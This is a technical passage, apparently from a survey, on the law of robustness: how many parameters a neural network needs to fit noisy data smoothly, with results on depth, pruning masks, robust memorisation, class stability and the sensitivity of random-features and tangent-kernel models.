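| Neurons m | Steepest measured slope | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

Using sixteen times as many neurons reduced the slope by only 14%, while √(n/m) fell by a factor of four. The networks satisfy the lower bound, but at larger widths their slopes are far above it. The penalty was only a proxy for the Lipschitz constant, and training did not reach its true minimum, so smoother networks of the same size may exist.

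### What the two-layer proof leaves open

The proof depends on kinks, so it doesn't cover smooth activations such as the sigmoid. For a smooth ψ, two neurons can form the difference

(ψ(u·x + η) − ψ(u·x)) / η,

which stays close to the derivative of ψ as η shrinks. With η = 0.001, the two neurons have coefficients of 1,000 and −1,000, yet their sum is gentle. A small Lipschitz constant therefore no longer limits the coefficients. This defeats the method of proof but does not show that the conjecture is false for smooth activations.

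For very small networks, Shmalo has a different argument that works for every Lipschitz activation. A network with one neuron plus a linear term depends on the input only through its projection onto a plane. If n points lie in a bounded region of a plane, many pairs are within a distance of order 1/√n of each other, and some of these pairs have opposite labels. The network must then have a Lipschitz constant at least of order √n, as the conjecture predicts. This requires n to be at least of order d log n. A refined version of the argument gives the conjectured bound for two and three neurons over a range of dimensions. The argument weakens as the number of neurons m grows, because points can be farther apart in more dimensions.

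The other gap is the factor log(mnd), which is about 25 for n = 60,000, d = 784 and m = 1,000. It lowers the bound from 7.7 to about 1.6 before constants. Shmalo can remove n from the logarithm if n is at least of order md² log(md), but for d = 784 this is about 4 million examples even for a single neuron, far more than the 60,000 here. When m is only slightly smaller than n, Shmalo shows that the bound without a logarithm would follow from one unproved estimate. Numerical searches have found no counterexample to that estimate.

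Shmalo concludes from the three-layer counterexample that two layers is the critical depth, beyond which the law needs a limit on the weights. But the counterexample uses the specially built activation σ, not ReLU, and Shmalo's proof covers only two layers, so neither settles whether the law needs that limit for three-layer ReLU networks.

### Depth

The universal law covers networks with any number of layers D, but its bound becomes weaker as D grows. A small change to a weight in an early layer passes through all the later layers, and each of them may amplify it. To keep the output accurate, the net must therefore record the weights of a deep network more precisely. Bubeck and Sellke show that J is at most R(WQp)^D, where W now limits the size of each weight, R is the largest input length and Q is the largest number of places that share one weight. The logarithm of J is proportional to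 D, and the law becomes

Lip(f) ≥ order of √(nd/(Dp)),

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of layers, this is the same as before. For a network with 100 layers, the bound falls to order 1 at about nd/100 parameters. Taken at face value, this would favour deep networks over wide ones of the same size.

The factor D largely disappears if the layers do not amplify their inputs much. Let B be the product of the layers' spectral norms, counting any norm below 1 as 1. B is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If every network in the class has B at most B̄, then J is at most B̄²QR√p, and the law becomes

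Lip(f) ≥ order of √(nd/(p log B̄)).

For example, take 100 layers, a million parameters, and W = Q = R = 1. The general estimate gives log J ≈ 1,400. If each layer stretches its input by a factor of at most 1.1, B̄ is about 14,000 and log J is only 26. With a factor of 2 per layer, log J is about 145 and again grows in proportion to D. If the layers never stretch their input, B̄ = 1 and depth does not affect the bound.

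A deep network could gain from the factor D only if B were exponentially larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, which would require its layers to stretch the input enormously and then undo it. Bubeck and Sellke know of no such example, and whether depth can replace parameters remains open. Many common training methods keep B moderate, either as regularisation or to prevent gradients from growing too large.

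### Sparse networks

Pruning leaves a network with fewer weights, but the choice of which weights to keep, called the mask, can also help to fit the data. Bubeck and Sellke account for this in the worst case. If only s of the p weights are non-zero, the logarithm of the net's size is at most

s · log(p(1 + 60WJ/ε)),

so each surviving weight costs an additional log p for its position. In a network with 100 million weights, this is 27 bits. The estimate is generous. If 5% of the weights survive, the number of possible masks amounts to only 5.7 bits per surviving weight, and if 1% survive, to 8.1 bits.

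At the other extreme, someone chooses the mask at random before seeing any data. The class is then an ordinary one with s parameters, and the positions cost nothing. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, proved a version of the law that covers everything in between. It replaces p by an effective parameter count,

p_eff = I(mask; data) + E[s] · log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε),

where E[s] is the average number of surviving weights. The first term is the mutual information between the mask and the training data, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. It is zero for a random mask and can never exceed the number of bits needed to write the mask down.

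The proof replaces the union bound, which allows for the worst function in the class, with a limit on correlation with the noise that depends on how much information the training procedure uses from the data. A procedure that uses only a little information cannot reliably pick out one of the rare smooth functions that correlate with the noise.

The resulting lower bound weakens as the required certainty increases. It is of order ε√(δnd/p_eff), where δ is the probability that it fails, so for δ = 1% it is ten times lower than it would be without the factor δ. The original law depends on δ only through a small added term. The difference arises because mutual information is an average, so a procedure could use very little information on most datasets and a great deal on a few.

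### What a pruning mask adds

Kumar and colleagues use the effective count to explain why it is hard to prune a network well before training it. Large networks often contain small subnetworks, known as lottery tickets, that reach the accuracy of the full network when trained alone. The standard way to find them is iterative magnitude pruning, which trains the whole network, deletes a fraction of the smallest weights, resets the rest to their initial values and repeats. Choosing the mask (the set of weights to keep) before training would avoid training the large network many times, but earlier comparisons found that methods that do this are barely better than deleting weights at random. Kumar and colleagues argue that a mask chosen after training contains information about the data and so acts as additional parameters, whereas a mask chosen before training contains little or none.

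How much the mask can add depends on how many bits each weight contributes. At the 19 bits per parameter of the earlier example, a mask that keeps 5% of the weights can raise the effective count by at most 30%, which lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant by 12%. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the ratio between the two counts grows without limit as the network becomes sparser, but it grows only logarithmically. Their comparison also leaves out the bits per weight. The mask would matter more if trained weights used only a few bits each, like the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers. The 5.7 bits needed to specify a weight's position would then exceed the information in its value. The theorem does not show this, because it counts each weight at the maximum information it could hold.

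A mask can also contain useless information. Writing part of the training data into it in binary, for example, would raise p_eff without improving the network's fit. The effective count therefore only limits what the network can do.

Kumar and colleagues' main experiments compared how much pruned networks can memorise. One trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 30 random points in 30 dimensions with random labels, with results averaged over 250 runs. Another trained a similar network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with strong random noise added to the images. A third trained a small convolutional network on noisy CIFAR-10 images. In all three, networks produced by iterative magnitude pruning memorised more of the training set than networks pruned before training with the same number of remaining weights. This fits the idea that the mask adds capacity. However,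 the Fashion-MNIST experiment kept the true labels and put the noise in the images, so it tests the law's premise less directly than random labels do.

They also tracked the correlation between a network's output and the label noise, which is central to the law's proof. They used a small network to label 1,000 inputs in 50 dimensions, added noise of variance 1 to the labels, and trained a larger network on them. The correlation rose during training, dropped each time they deleted 20% of the remaining weights, and rose again with further training. After about nine rounds, with roughly 10% of the weights left, it began to decline and did not recover. Adding enough noise to the training updates made the correlation vanish, which suggests that the network acquires information about the label noise through its gradients.

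The two experiments did not measure Lipschitz constants, so they support the effective count as a measure of capacity but do not test the bound on smoothness. They also did not directly measure how much information the mask contains about the data, which is feasible only for tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues measured this for a network with 21 parameters, trained on six points with three binary coordinates each. Masks chosen after training contained more information about the data than masks from SNIP and GraSP, two methods that use the data to choose a mask before training. Masks from a third method, SynFlow, contain none because it does not use the data.

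## Other definitions of robustness and their cost in parameters

The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of a function anywhere, even where there are no data, so it can be large for a classifier that is robust at every data point. Suppose there are cats at (1, 0) and (1, 2) and dogs at (−1, 0) and (−1, 2). Let the score be 1000·x₁, cut off at 1 and −1, so that it equals +1 on both cats and −1 on both dogs. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so the guaranteed radius |f(x)|/L is only 0.001 at each data point. But the predicted class changes only at the line x₁ = 0, which is at distance 1 from every data point. The score is steep only within 0.001 of that line, where there are no data.

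Replacing 1,000 with 1 leaves every decision unchanged and reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1. We can similarly replace any classifier that answers +1 or −1 with its signed distance. At an input x, this is the distance from x to the nearest input with the opposite answer, positive where the answer is +1 and negative where it is −1. The signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the classifier gives every training point its label and keeps that label within a radius r, we can divide the signed distance by r and cut it off at 1 and −1. The result fits all the labels with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. A robust classifier therefore always has a smooth counterpart, but the counterpart may need a much larger network.

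### Average slopes and the Barron norm

Some measures of smoothness do not trade off with network size. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can interpolate the data even if its average squared slope over random inputs is exponentially small. One example is the network with one ReLU neuron per data point. In 784 dimensions, the 60,000 caps on which its neurons are active cover less than 10⁻²⁷⁰ of the sphere. Random inputs almost never land in these caps around the training points, so the average slope is practically zero, and the law has to be stated for the largest slope instead.

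The Barron norm of a two-layer network is the sum, over all neurons, of the size of the output weight times the length of the weight vector. The Barron norm of a function is the smallest such sum over all networks that represent it. Bubeck and Sellke cite earlier work by Bubeck, Eldan, Lee and Mikulincer, in which a single network is close to optimal in both Barron norm and number of neurons.

This doesn't contradict the law, because the Barron norm adds up slopes that may occur in different places. The network with one neuron per data point has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, but its neurons' weights add up to 10n, or 600,000 for 60,000 points. The smallest Barron norm that fits random labels is of order √n up to logarithmic factors, or about 245 for the same 60,000 points. A network with that norm could have a Lipschitz constant as large as 245, so the norm guarantees a radius of only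 about 0.004.

### Robust memorisation

A classifier robustly memorises a dataset if it outputs each training point's label throughout a ball around that point. Balls with different labels must not overlap, which limits their radius. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, therefore measure the radius relative to the largest possible one. Their robustness ratio ρ is the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. For example, if the closest cat and dog are 1.4 apart, balls of radius 0.35 have ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary memorisation. At ρ = 1 the closest balls touch, so no continuous function can output the correct label throughout both.

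Only the size of the balls relative to the scale of the inputs matters. If we double all the inputs and halve the weights in a network's first layer, the network gives the same answers on balls twice as large, with the same number of parameters.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved an early lower bound in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Suppose that, for any n points more than 2r apart and any labels, a class of classifiers contains one that gives each point's label throughout the ball of radius r around it. Then the class has a VC dimension of at least order nd. The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which the functions in a class can assign every combination of labels.

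The proof places a cluster of d points around a centre c, each a tiny step from c along a different coordinate axis. For any choice of labels y₁, …, y_d, the plane through c perpendicular to the vector (y₁, …, y_d) separates the points labelled +1 from those labelled −1. Because a ball's surface is almost flat up close, if the cluster is small enough, a ball of radius r on each side of the plane can contain all the points on that side without crossing the plane. The class can give these two balls opposite labels, so it can label the d points in any way. Each cluster uses two of the n balls, so n/2 clusters give nd/2 points, or 23.5 million for a dataset the size of MNIST. By comparison, ordinary memorisation needs a VC dimension of only about n.

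Bubeck and Sellke describe this result as a restricted version of their law for Lipschitz constants of order 1. Gao and colleagues require their class to handle every well-separated dataset, including clusters designed to be difficult, whereas the law concerns random data.

### From VC dimension to parameters

A ReLU network with p parameters and D layers has a VC dimension of at most order D·p·log p. With a fixed number of layers, a VC dimension of order nd therefore requires at least about nd parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. A network with few neurons per layer can have almost as many layers as parameters, which raises the bound on its VC dimension to about p². The lower bound on the number of parameters then falls to about √(nd), or about 6,900 for MNIST.

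Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved this lower bound of √(nd) in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They also proved an upper bound, showing that for ρ below 1/2, a ReLU network with about nd non-zero weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly memorise any n points.

The lower bound of √(nd) holds only for sufficiently large ρ, because the two balls in each cluster almost touch. Kim and colleagues worked out how the argument depends on ρ and found that the VC dimension must be at least of order n/(1 − ρ²), up to a limit of nd. At d = 784, this bound reaches order nd only when ρ is above 0.9993. At ρ = 0.9, 1/(1 − ρ²) is only about 5.

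### How wide the network must be

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2021 that a ReLU network with 12 neurons per layer and about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can memorise n points if it doesn't have to be robust. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) examines whether such narrow networks can also be robust.

For a width k below d, they proved that some dataset defeats every network of that width, however deep, if

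ρ > 4,832 · n^(−2/k).

In the other direction, a network of width k can robustly memorise every dataset if

ρ ≤ n^(−2/(k−6)) / (4√(e·d)).

With a fixed width, the guaranteed ratio must shrink like a power of n. A width of order log n is necessary and sufficient for a ratio that does not depend on n. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, 28 neurons per layer are enough for a ratio of ρ = 0.002. At this size, the lower bound rules out only networks with one or two neurons per layer because its constant is so large. The bounds also differ by a factor of √d, which Egosi and colleagues trace to a loose step in their projection argument. With at least d + 6 neurons per layer, any ratio below 1 is possible, but the required depth grows as ρ approaches 1.

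Dimension matters because the first layer of a network with k neurons reduces d coordinates to k numbers. The network gives the same output for any two inputs that produce the same k numbers. If those inputs lie in balls with different labels, the network misclassifies at least one of them.

Kim and colleagues turned this into a lower bound that depends on ρ. They gave one label to the d points (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, and the other label to the origin. The smallest distance between points with different labels is 1, so the balls have radius ρ/2. The output of a first layer with m neurons doesn't change when the input moves along any direction in some subspace of dimension at least d − m. At least one of the d points lies within √(m/d) of this subspace. If √(m/d) is less than ρ, some input in that point's ball and some input in the origin's ball produce the same first-layer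 output, so the network can't give them different labels. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d neurons, each with d weights. For ρ = 0.5 and d = 784, that is 196 neurons and about 154,000 weights.

### How many parameters each ratio takes

Kim and colleagues combined the width argument with the VC dimension. For n larger than d, the number of parameters must be at least of order

(ρ²d + 1)·d + √n · min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d).

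They also constructed networks for every ρ between 0 and 1. Their upper bounds leave out logarithms and the d weights that a single first-layer neuron needs anyway:

- For ρ up to 1/(5n√d), order √n parameters are enough, as for ordinary memorisation.
- For ρ between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), order n·d^(1/4)·√ρ parameters are enough, with an arbitrarily small error. This rises from about √n to about n.
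- For larger ρ, order nd²ρ⁴ parameters are enough. This rises from about n to nd².

All the constructions begin with a projection onto fewer dimensions. Projecting from d to d′ dimensions multiplies distances by about √(d′/d), but the balls keep their radius. The balls stay apart if d′ is at least about 6ρ²d. For small ρ, order log n dimensions are enough. The network then divides the projected space into numbered cells, so it only has to memorise one label per occupied cell.

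If the balls are tiny, the grid can be placed so that each ball lies inside a single cell. Larger balls cross the cell walls, so the network processes the points in groups and shifts the grid for each group. Near the walls, a continuous network can only approximate the jump from one cell number to the next. This causes the error in the middle range, which is the share of each ball's volume that the network labels wrongly. Keeping this share small protects against random changes, but an attacker can search for the small regions where the network fails. For exact robustness at these ratios, the construction of Egosi and colleagues takes about n parameters.

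For large ρ, d′ is proportional to ρ²d. A layer that connects d′ neurons to d′ others has d′² weights, and the network needs a number of such layers proportional to n, so the total number of weights is proportional to nd′², or nd²ρ⁴. Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros, whereas Li and colleagues count only non-zero weights, so Li and colleagues' upper bound is nd rather than nd².

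### Comparison with the law of robustness

A function with Lipschitz constant L that fits labels of +1 and −1 keeps the right sign within 1/L of every training point. Random points are about 1.4 apart, so the function's robustness ratio is about 1.4/L. A smooth fit is therefore a robust memoriser, so lower bounds on robust memorisation also apply to smooth fits, up to constants.

The converse does not hold for parameter counts. A robust memoriser can be arbitrarily steep between the balls. It can also use extremely precise weights, whereas the universal law limits the size of the weights and their effect on the output. The high precision explains how √n parameters can be enough. Fitting every labelling of 60,000 points takes at least 60,000 bits, so a network with √60,000 ≈ 245 weights needs about 245 bits per weight.

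The law also covers robust memorisation of random labels if we count bits instead of parameters. Take a class of N classifiers and replace each one with its signed distance to the decision boundary, divided by r and cut off at 1 and −1. This gives at most N functions with Lipschitz constant 1/r. A classifier that robustly memorises the data with radius r becomes a function that fits every label exactly. By the law for finite classes, 1/r must be at least of order √(nd/log N), so log N must be at least of order ndr². If every weight has the same fixed number of bits, a network therefore needs at least order ndρ² weights, and at least order n to fit the labels at all.

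The table compares these bounds for n = 60,000 and d = 784, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Ratio ρ | Sufficient for any dataset | Necessary for some dataset, at any precision | Necessary for random data, at fixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.001 | 60,000 (11,000 with a small error) | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.036 (1/√d) | 60,000 | 1,800 | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 million | 7,200 | 470,000 |
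| 0.5 | 2.3 billion | 155,000 | 12 million |

Robustness needs no extra parameters at ρ = 10⁻⁷, but such tiny balls are of no practical use. From ρ = 0.1 upwards, the gap between the first two columns is very large. Part of it comes from counting weights that are zero, since the network of Li and colleagues has only about 47 million non-zero weights for any ρ below 0.5. The last column is the law's estimate, which is close to the truth for functions in general because the projected bump functions that attain the law also need about ndρ² parameters. It is still unknown how many parameters ReLU networks with unlimited precision need at moderate ρ.

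### Class stability

Robust memorisation concerns only the surroundings of the training points. Class stability, which von Berg and colleagues use, is the average distance from a new input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. It depends only on the network's decisions, so multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. It also makes sense for classifiers without a useful Lipschitz constant, such as networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

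Their law for finite classes has the same form as the original. Consider N classifiers with log N at least n, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry with constant c. Suppose that even the best classifier in the class has an error rate of at least R* on new data. If n is large enough, then with high probability, every classifier whose training error is at most R* − ε has a class stability below

max( (3K/ε) · √(c log N/(nd)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)) ),

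where K is a universal constant. Writing p for log N, stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)), so 1/S plays the role of the Lipschitz constant, where S is the stability. With p = n, stability is at most of order 1/√d, and a stability of order 1 takes p of order nd. The proof uses the signed distance in place of a smooth model. This requires that the input space is connected and that the region with answer +1 includes its boundary. Without these conditions, von Berg and colleagues obtain a Rademacher bound that is weaker by a factor of √(log N/n).

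A simple classifier shows that the order √(p/(nd)) is about right for random data. The 30,000 training points labelled −1 are divided into 7,500 groups of four, and each group gets the shortest vector w with w·x = 1 on all four of its points. The classifier answers −1 if w·x exceeds 1/2 for at least one group, and +1 otherwise. In 784 dimensions, it fits random data with about 5.9 million parameters. A typical new input is about 0.11 from the decision boundary, roughly a third of √(p/(nd)) = 0.35.

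For classes with continuous parameters, class stability alone is not enough. For example, the classifiers sgn(w·tanh x), with a single input x and a single parameter w, each have one boundary point, so their stability can be high. But changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 flips the label of every input except x = 0. Nearby parameters therefore don't always give similar classifiers, and the covering-net argument fails.

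von Berg and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure based on the score g, the average of |g(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of g. They call it normalised co-stability. It is never larger than the class stability, because |g(x)|/L is a guaranteed radius. For models that fit below the class's best error on new data, it is at most of order √(p/(nd)), up to logarithms. The logarithm contains the precision of the net. Their corollary allows any precision, but the Rademacher bound behind it has an extra term that is small only if the net is fine enough.

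### Measured stability on MNIST and CIFAR-10

von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and networks with 0-or-1 neurons on MNIST. Training continued until a network classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

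To estimate class stability, they attacked each test image with several methods at seven radii from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the smallest change that altered the answer. If no attack succeeded, they recorded 2. This happened for fewer than 10% of images, mostly with the largest networks, so the estimate tends to understate those networks' stability. An attack may also miss the smallest change that would alter the answer, which overstates stability.

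On CIFAR-10, class stability and normalised co-stability increased with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed a similar pattern, but weight norms did not. The convolutional networks and the networks with 0-or-1 neurons also became more stable as they grew.

Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at around 50%, however, and class stability includes wrong answers, so about half of the measured distances belong to them. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the limited stability of the best possible classifier, and argue that at 50% accuracy the same reasoning applies to the best classifier that such networks can represent. The law does not predict levelling off at this size, because its upper bound on stability is still rising with the number of parameters. The largest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters, while nd is 154 million if d counts every colour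 value.

On MNIST, stability at first fell with width for the eight-layer networks. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Cross-entropy training keeps pushing scores apart after the answers are correct, so longer training can increase stability. When all the networks trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. Extending the widths to 16,384 also made stability rise with width again among the wider networks. The results are consistent with the law, but they also show that factors other than size affect stability, and they don't test the predicted rate √(p/(nd)).

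### Robustness on new data

The law of robustness relates training error to smoothness, but users care about robust test error, the error on new inputs that someone has altered. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a small robust test error should go with a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, and they call the relation between the three an open problem.

If the two classes are well separated, a smooth and perfectly robust classifier exists. Li and colleagues write it down for classes A and B that are at least 2s apart. Let a(x) and b(x) be the distances from x to A and to B. The function

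(b(x) − a(x)) / (a(x) + b(x))

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s and keeps the right sign everywhere within a distance s of the data. The open question is how large a network must be to approximate it. A ReLU network of size exponential in d is always enough. In the worst case, exponential size is necessary even without an attack.

Networks of ordinary size often classify well despite that worst case, so Li and colleagues also studied data that a single hyperplane separates. Without an attack, an efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier for such data with error rate β from about d/β² examples. But for every robustness radius below s, there are linearly separable data on which a network must be exponentially large in d to bring its robust test error below a fixed constant.

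Li and colleagues start with a grid of points in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K values per coordinate. Each grid point receives an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below 1/2 for the other. Without an attack, the last coordinate reveals the label. An attacker who can move points slightly further than the last coordinate's distance from 1/2 can set that coordinate to exactly 1/2, so the label can be determined only from the position in the grid. A robust network must therefore have memorised the labels of most of the K^(d−1) grid points. Li and colleagues show that such a network needs at least order K^((d−1)/6) parameters. With K = 10 and d = 784, this is about 10¹³⁰.

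The same argument applies to any model whose VC dimension is at most a power of its number of parameters. It does not show that a larger network would solve the problem in practice, because the labels on the grid follow no pattern and a training set gives no information about the grid points it leaves out. Under attack, even a network of unlimited size would do no better than chance at those points.

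If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in k instead of d, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. This lowers both bounds considerably. The lower bound of Li and colleagues is then of order (2s·√(d/k))^(−k/2), where s is now the largest change in any single coordinate. For d = 784 and k = 10, roughly the estimated dimension of MNIST, this bound is about 5,700 parameters at s = 0.01 and gives no restriction once s exceeds 0.056.

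Li and colleagues conjecture that trained networks have low robust test accuracy because their expressive power is limited, not because of the training algorithms. The theorem for separable data shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that images resemble the grid. Gao and colleagues note that larger networks reduce the robust training loss much more than the robust test loss, and that the number of training examples also matters. If size were the main obstacle, larger networks should help more on new data.

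### Noise and the robust generalisation gap

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law's premise directly to robust test error. Their robust error is the average squared error after an attacker has moved each input by up to r in the worst direction. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and training error T, its error at an altered training point exceeds the error at the original by at most Lr, so

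robust training error ≤ (√T + Lr)².

The robust test error is at least σ², because no model can do better even without an attack. For a model that fits ε below the noise level, the gap between the two is therefore at least

ε − 2Lr·√(σ² − ε) − L²r².

For the annotator who mislabels 10% of photographs, σ² is 0.36. A model that interpolates with L = 1 has a robust training error of at most 0.01 against changes of length 0.1, but its robust test error is at least 0.36. Smoothness lowers the robust training error but doesn't reduce the noise in new labels, so the guaranteed gap is largest for the smoothest models. A model with nd parameters that interpolates noisy labels smoothly can therefore have a robust training error close to zero and still make large errors on new data.

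More and colleagues then ask whether this gap forces the function to be steeper. For bounded inputs in d dimensions, they obtain a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues found without an attack. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound depends on r, and for a fixed r it levels off at a value proportional to 1/r as n grows.

This dependence on r makes the bound weaker, because the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues still applies to functions with a small robust loss and grows at least as fast as the new formula. None of these bounds contains the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that this number appears only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

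## Whether ordinary training of large models yields smooth functions

The law of robustness is a lower bound on the number of parameters that a smooth fit to noisy data needs. It does not guarantee that a model with that many parameters will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke attained the bound by placing a bump around each training point, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a similar function. Theorists can calculate what it finds for some simplified networks, but there are only estimates for real ones.

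### The conjecture that two-layer networks attain the trade-off

Bubeck and colleagues paired their lower bound for two-layer networks with a conjectured upper bound. They conjectured that if the number of neurons m is between n/d and n, up to constant factors, and n is at most a fixed power of d, then for some activation function, with high probability on generic data, a network can fit every label with a Lipschitz constant of at most C√(n/m). Networks with fewer than about n/d neurons cannot fit the labels at all. With many more than n neurons, √(n/m) would be smaller than the Lipschitz constant needed to fit points with opposite labels, given the distance between them.

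For the activation ψ(t) = t² without bias terms, Bubeck and colleagues proved that every network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd)/m. With n = 60,000, d = 784 and m = 200, √(nd)/m is about 34, twice the conjectured √(n/m) of about 17. Quadratic networks can therefore match the conjecture only when m is close to d. For other activations, the known constructions reach √(n/m) only at the two ends of the range of m.

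The conjecture only requires that a smooth network exists, but Bubeck and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ReLU networks on generic data with n between 100 and 2,000 and kept the runs that fitted the random labels almost exactly. The largest gradient at 1,000 new random points grew roughly linearly with √(n/m), as the conjecture predicts. But gradients at random points can miss steep places near the training data, and in Shmalo's experiments the steepest measured slope hardly fell as m grew.

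### Sensitivity at a new input

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) examines when having many parameters is enough to make a model robust. It studies models of the form f(x) = Φ(x)·θ, where Φ turns the input into p fixed features and training adjusts only the weights θ. Gradient descent on the squared error then converges to the interpolating weights closest to its starting point, so the trained model has an explicit formula.

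They considered two such models. The random features model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training changes only its m output weights and p = m. The tangent kernel (NTK) model is the linear approximation of a two-layer network around its random initial weights, and has about md parameters. Very wide networks with a suitable initialisation behave much like this approximation throughout training. Researchers call this lazy training because the weights barely move.

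Suppose an attacker may change an input z by a fraction δ of its length. To first order, the output changes by at most δ · ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖. Bombari and colleagues therefore define the sensitivity of the model at z as

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖.

They count a model as robust if its sensitivity S at a typical test input stays of order 1 as n and d grow. Rescaling all the inputs doesn't change S.

For inputs of length 1, the sensitivity S(z) is the slope at z, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the largest slope anywhere. Sensitivity describes an attacker who chooses the change to the input but not the input itself. High sensitivity at typical inputs implies a large Lipschitz constant, but low sensitivity does not imply a small one. Negative results about smoothness are therefore stronger when they concern sensitivity rather than the Lipschitz constant, and positive results are weaker.

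### Random features stay steep at every size

Bombari and colleagues show that ordinary training of a random features model does not yield a smooth function, under certain assumptions. The inputs have length √d, average zero and satisfy isoperimetry, and the labels are a function of the input plus independent noise. Up to logarithms, m must grow faster than both n and d, so the model interpolates, and n must grow more slowly than d^1.5. The activation φ must be smooth, and the average of its derivative over a standard Gaussian variable must not be zero. Tanh and a smoothed ReLU meet this last condition, but t² does not, because its derivative 2t averages to zero.

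Under these assumptions, the sensitivity at a new input is at least of order n^(1/6) with high probability, however many neurons the model has. The exponent is small, and n^(1/6) is only 6.3 for 60,000 examples. But the proof gives a larger value for most n, in three steps:

1. The gradient of the trained model at z equals A(z)Y, where Y is the list of labels and A(z) is a d × n matrix that does not depend on them. Independent noise with standard deviation σ therefore contributes a gradient of length about σ‖A(z)‖, where ‖A(z)‖ is the root of the sum of the squared entries.
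2. Up to a correction, ‖A(z)‖ is at least the size of an "interaction matrix" divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel, the n × n matrix of inner products between the training points' centred features. For n of at least d, this eigenvalue is at most of order mn/d.
3. The interaction matrix measures how the features' slopes at z align with the features of the training points. Its size is about a²m√(n/d), where a is the average derivative of φ.

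Dividing the two cancels m and leaves ‖A(z)‖ of order √(d/n). Multiplying by ‖z‖ = √d gives a sensitivity of at least order d/√n for a fixed noise level. The correction in step 2 is negligible only if n is well below d^1.5, and in that range d/√n is always larger than n^(1/6).

For example, with n = 1,600 and d = 1,000, d/√n is 25 at every model size. The law's lower bound, √(nd/p), falls from 12.6 at 10,000 parameters to 1 at 1.6 million. Larger models stay steep even though the law no longer restricts them.

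The cause is that an activation such as tanh behaves partly like a straight line, so the model contains a linear function w·x alongside its non-linear features. Gradient descent keeps the output weights small and fits some of the noise through this linear part. Fitting noise this way requires a w with a large norm, as it does in linear models. Adding neurons does not change the balance between the linear and non-linear parts.

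The assumption on n excludes the full MNIST training set, which has 60,000 images, because 784^1.5 is only about 22,000. The bound d/√n also falls to order 1 once n reaches d², so the same argument could not show that random features are fragile on datasets that large. Bombari and colleagues leave open whether the assumption can be relaxed.

### The tangent kernel model with an even activation

An activation is even if φ(−t) = φ(t), as for t². For the tangent kernel model with an even activation, Bombari and colleagues proved an upper bound on sensitivity of order

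log m · (1 + √(n/m)) · √(n/m).

The inputs satisfy the same conditions as before, and the labels can be arbitrary as long as their typical size is of order 1. The number of parameters, md, must exceed n up to logarithmic factors, and m can be at most of order d. The network consists of two halves that start with identical weights and opposite signs, so its output is zero before training.

If m is at least of order n, the bound becomes log m · √(n/m), which is √(nd/p) up to the logarithm. Bombari and colleagues conclude that the model saturates the law and that the conjecture of Bubeck and colleagues holds, though for a slightly different notion of sensitivity. This match covers only the robust end of the conjectured range, because it requires m of at least order n, where √(n/m) is of order 1 or less. For smaller m, the guarantee is of order n/m. With ten examples per neuron, n/m is 10, while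 the conjectured value is √10, or about 3.2. Since m is at most of order d, the robust case also requires n to be at most of order d, which is about 3,000 images for CIFAR-10.

As m grows past n, the bound can also fall below 1. A function that fits labels of +1 and −1 on inputs of length 1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so the theorem cannot be bounding the Lipschitz constant in that case. Still, it shows that gradient descent on the tangent kernel model, and so on some wide two-layer networks, finds an interpolating function that is flat at typical new inputs, without anyone designing it by hand.

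Symmetry helps by removing the linear part. With an even activation, the tangent kernel model gives x and −x the same output, so it cannot contain a term w·x. This does not hurt the fit on random data, where −x is almost never another training point. But on centred data, the model cannot learn any rule whose answer flips when the input changes sign, such as whether the left half of an image is brighter than the right. Bombari and colleagues suspect that the symmetry may be fundamental to robustness, but their proof uses it mainly to simplify the calculation.

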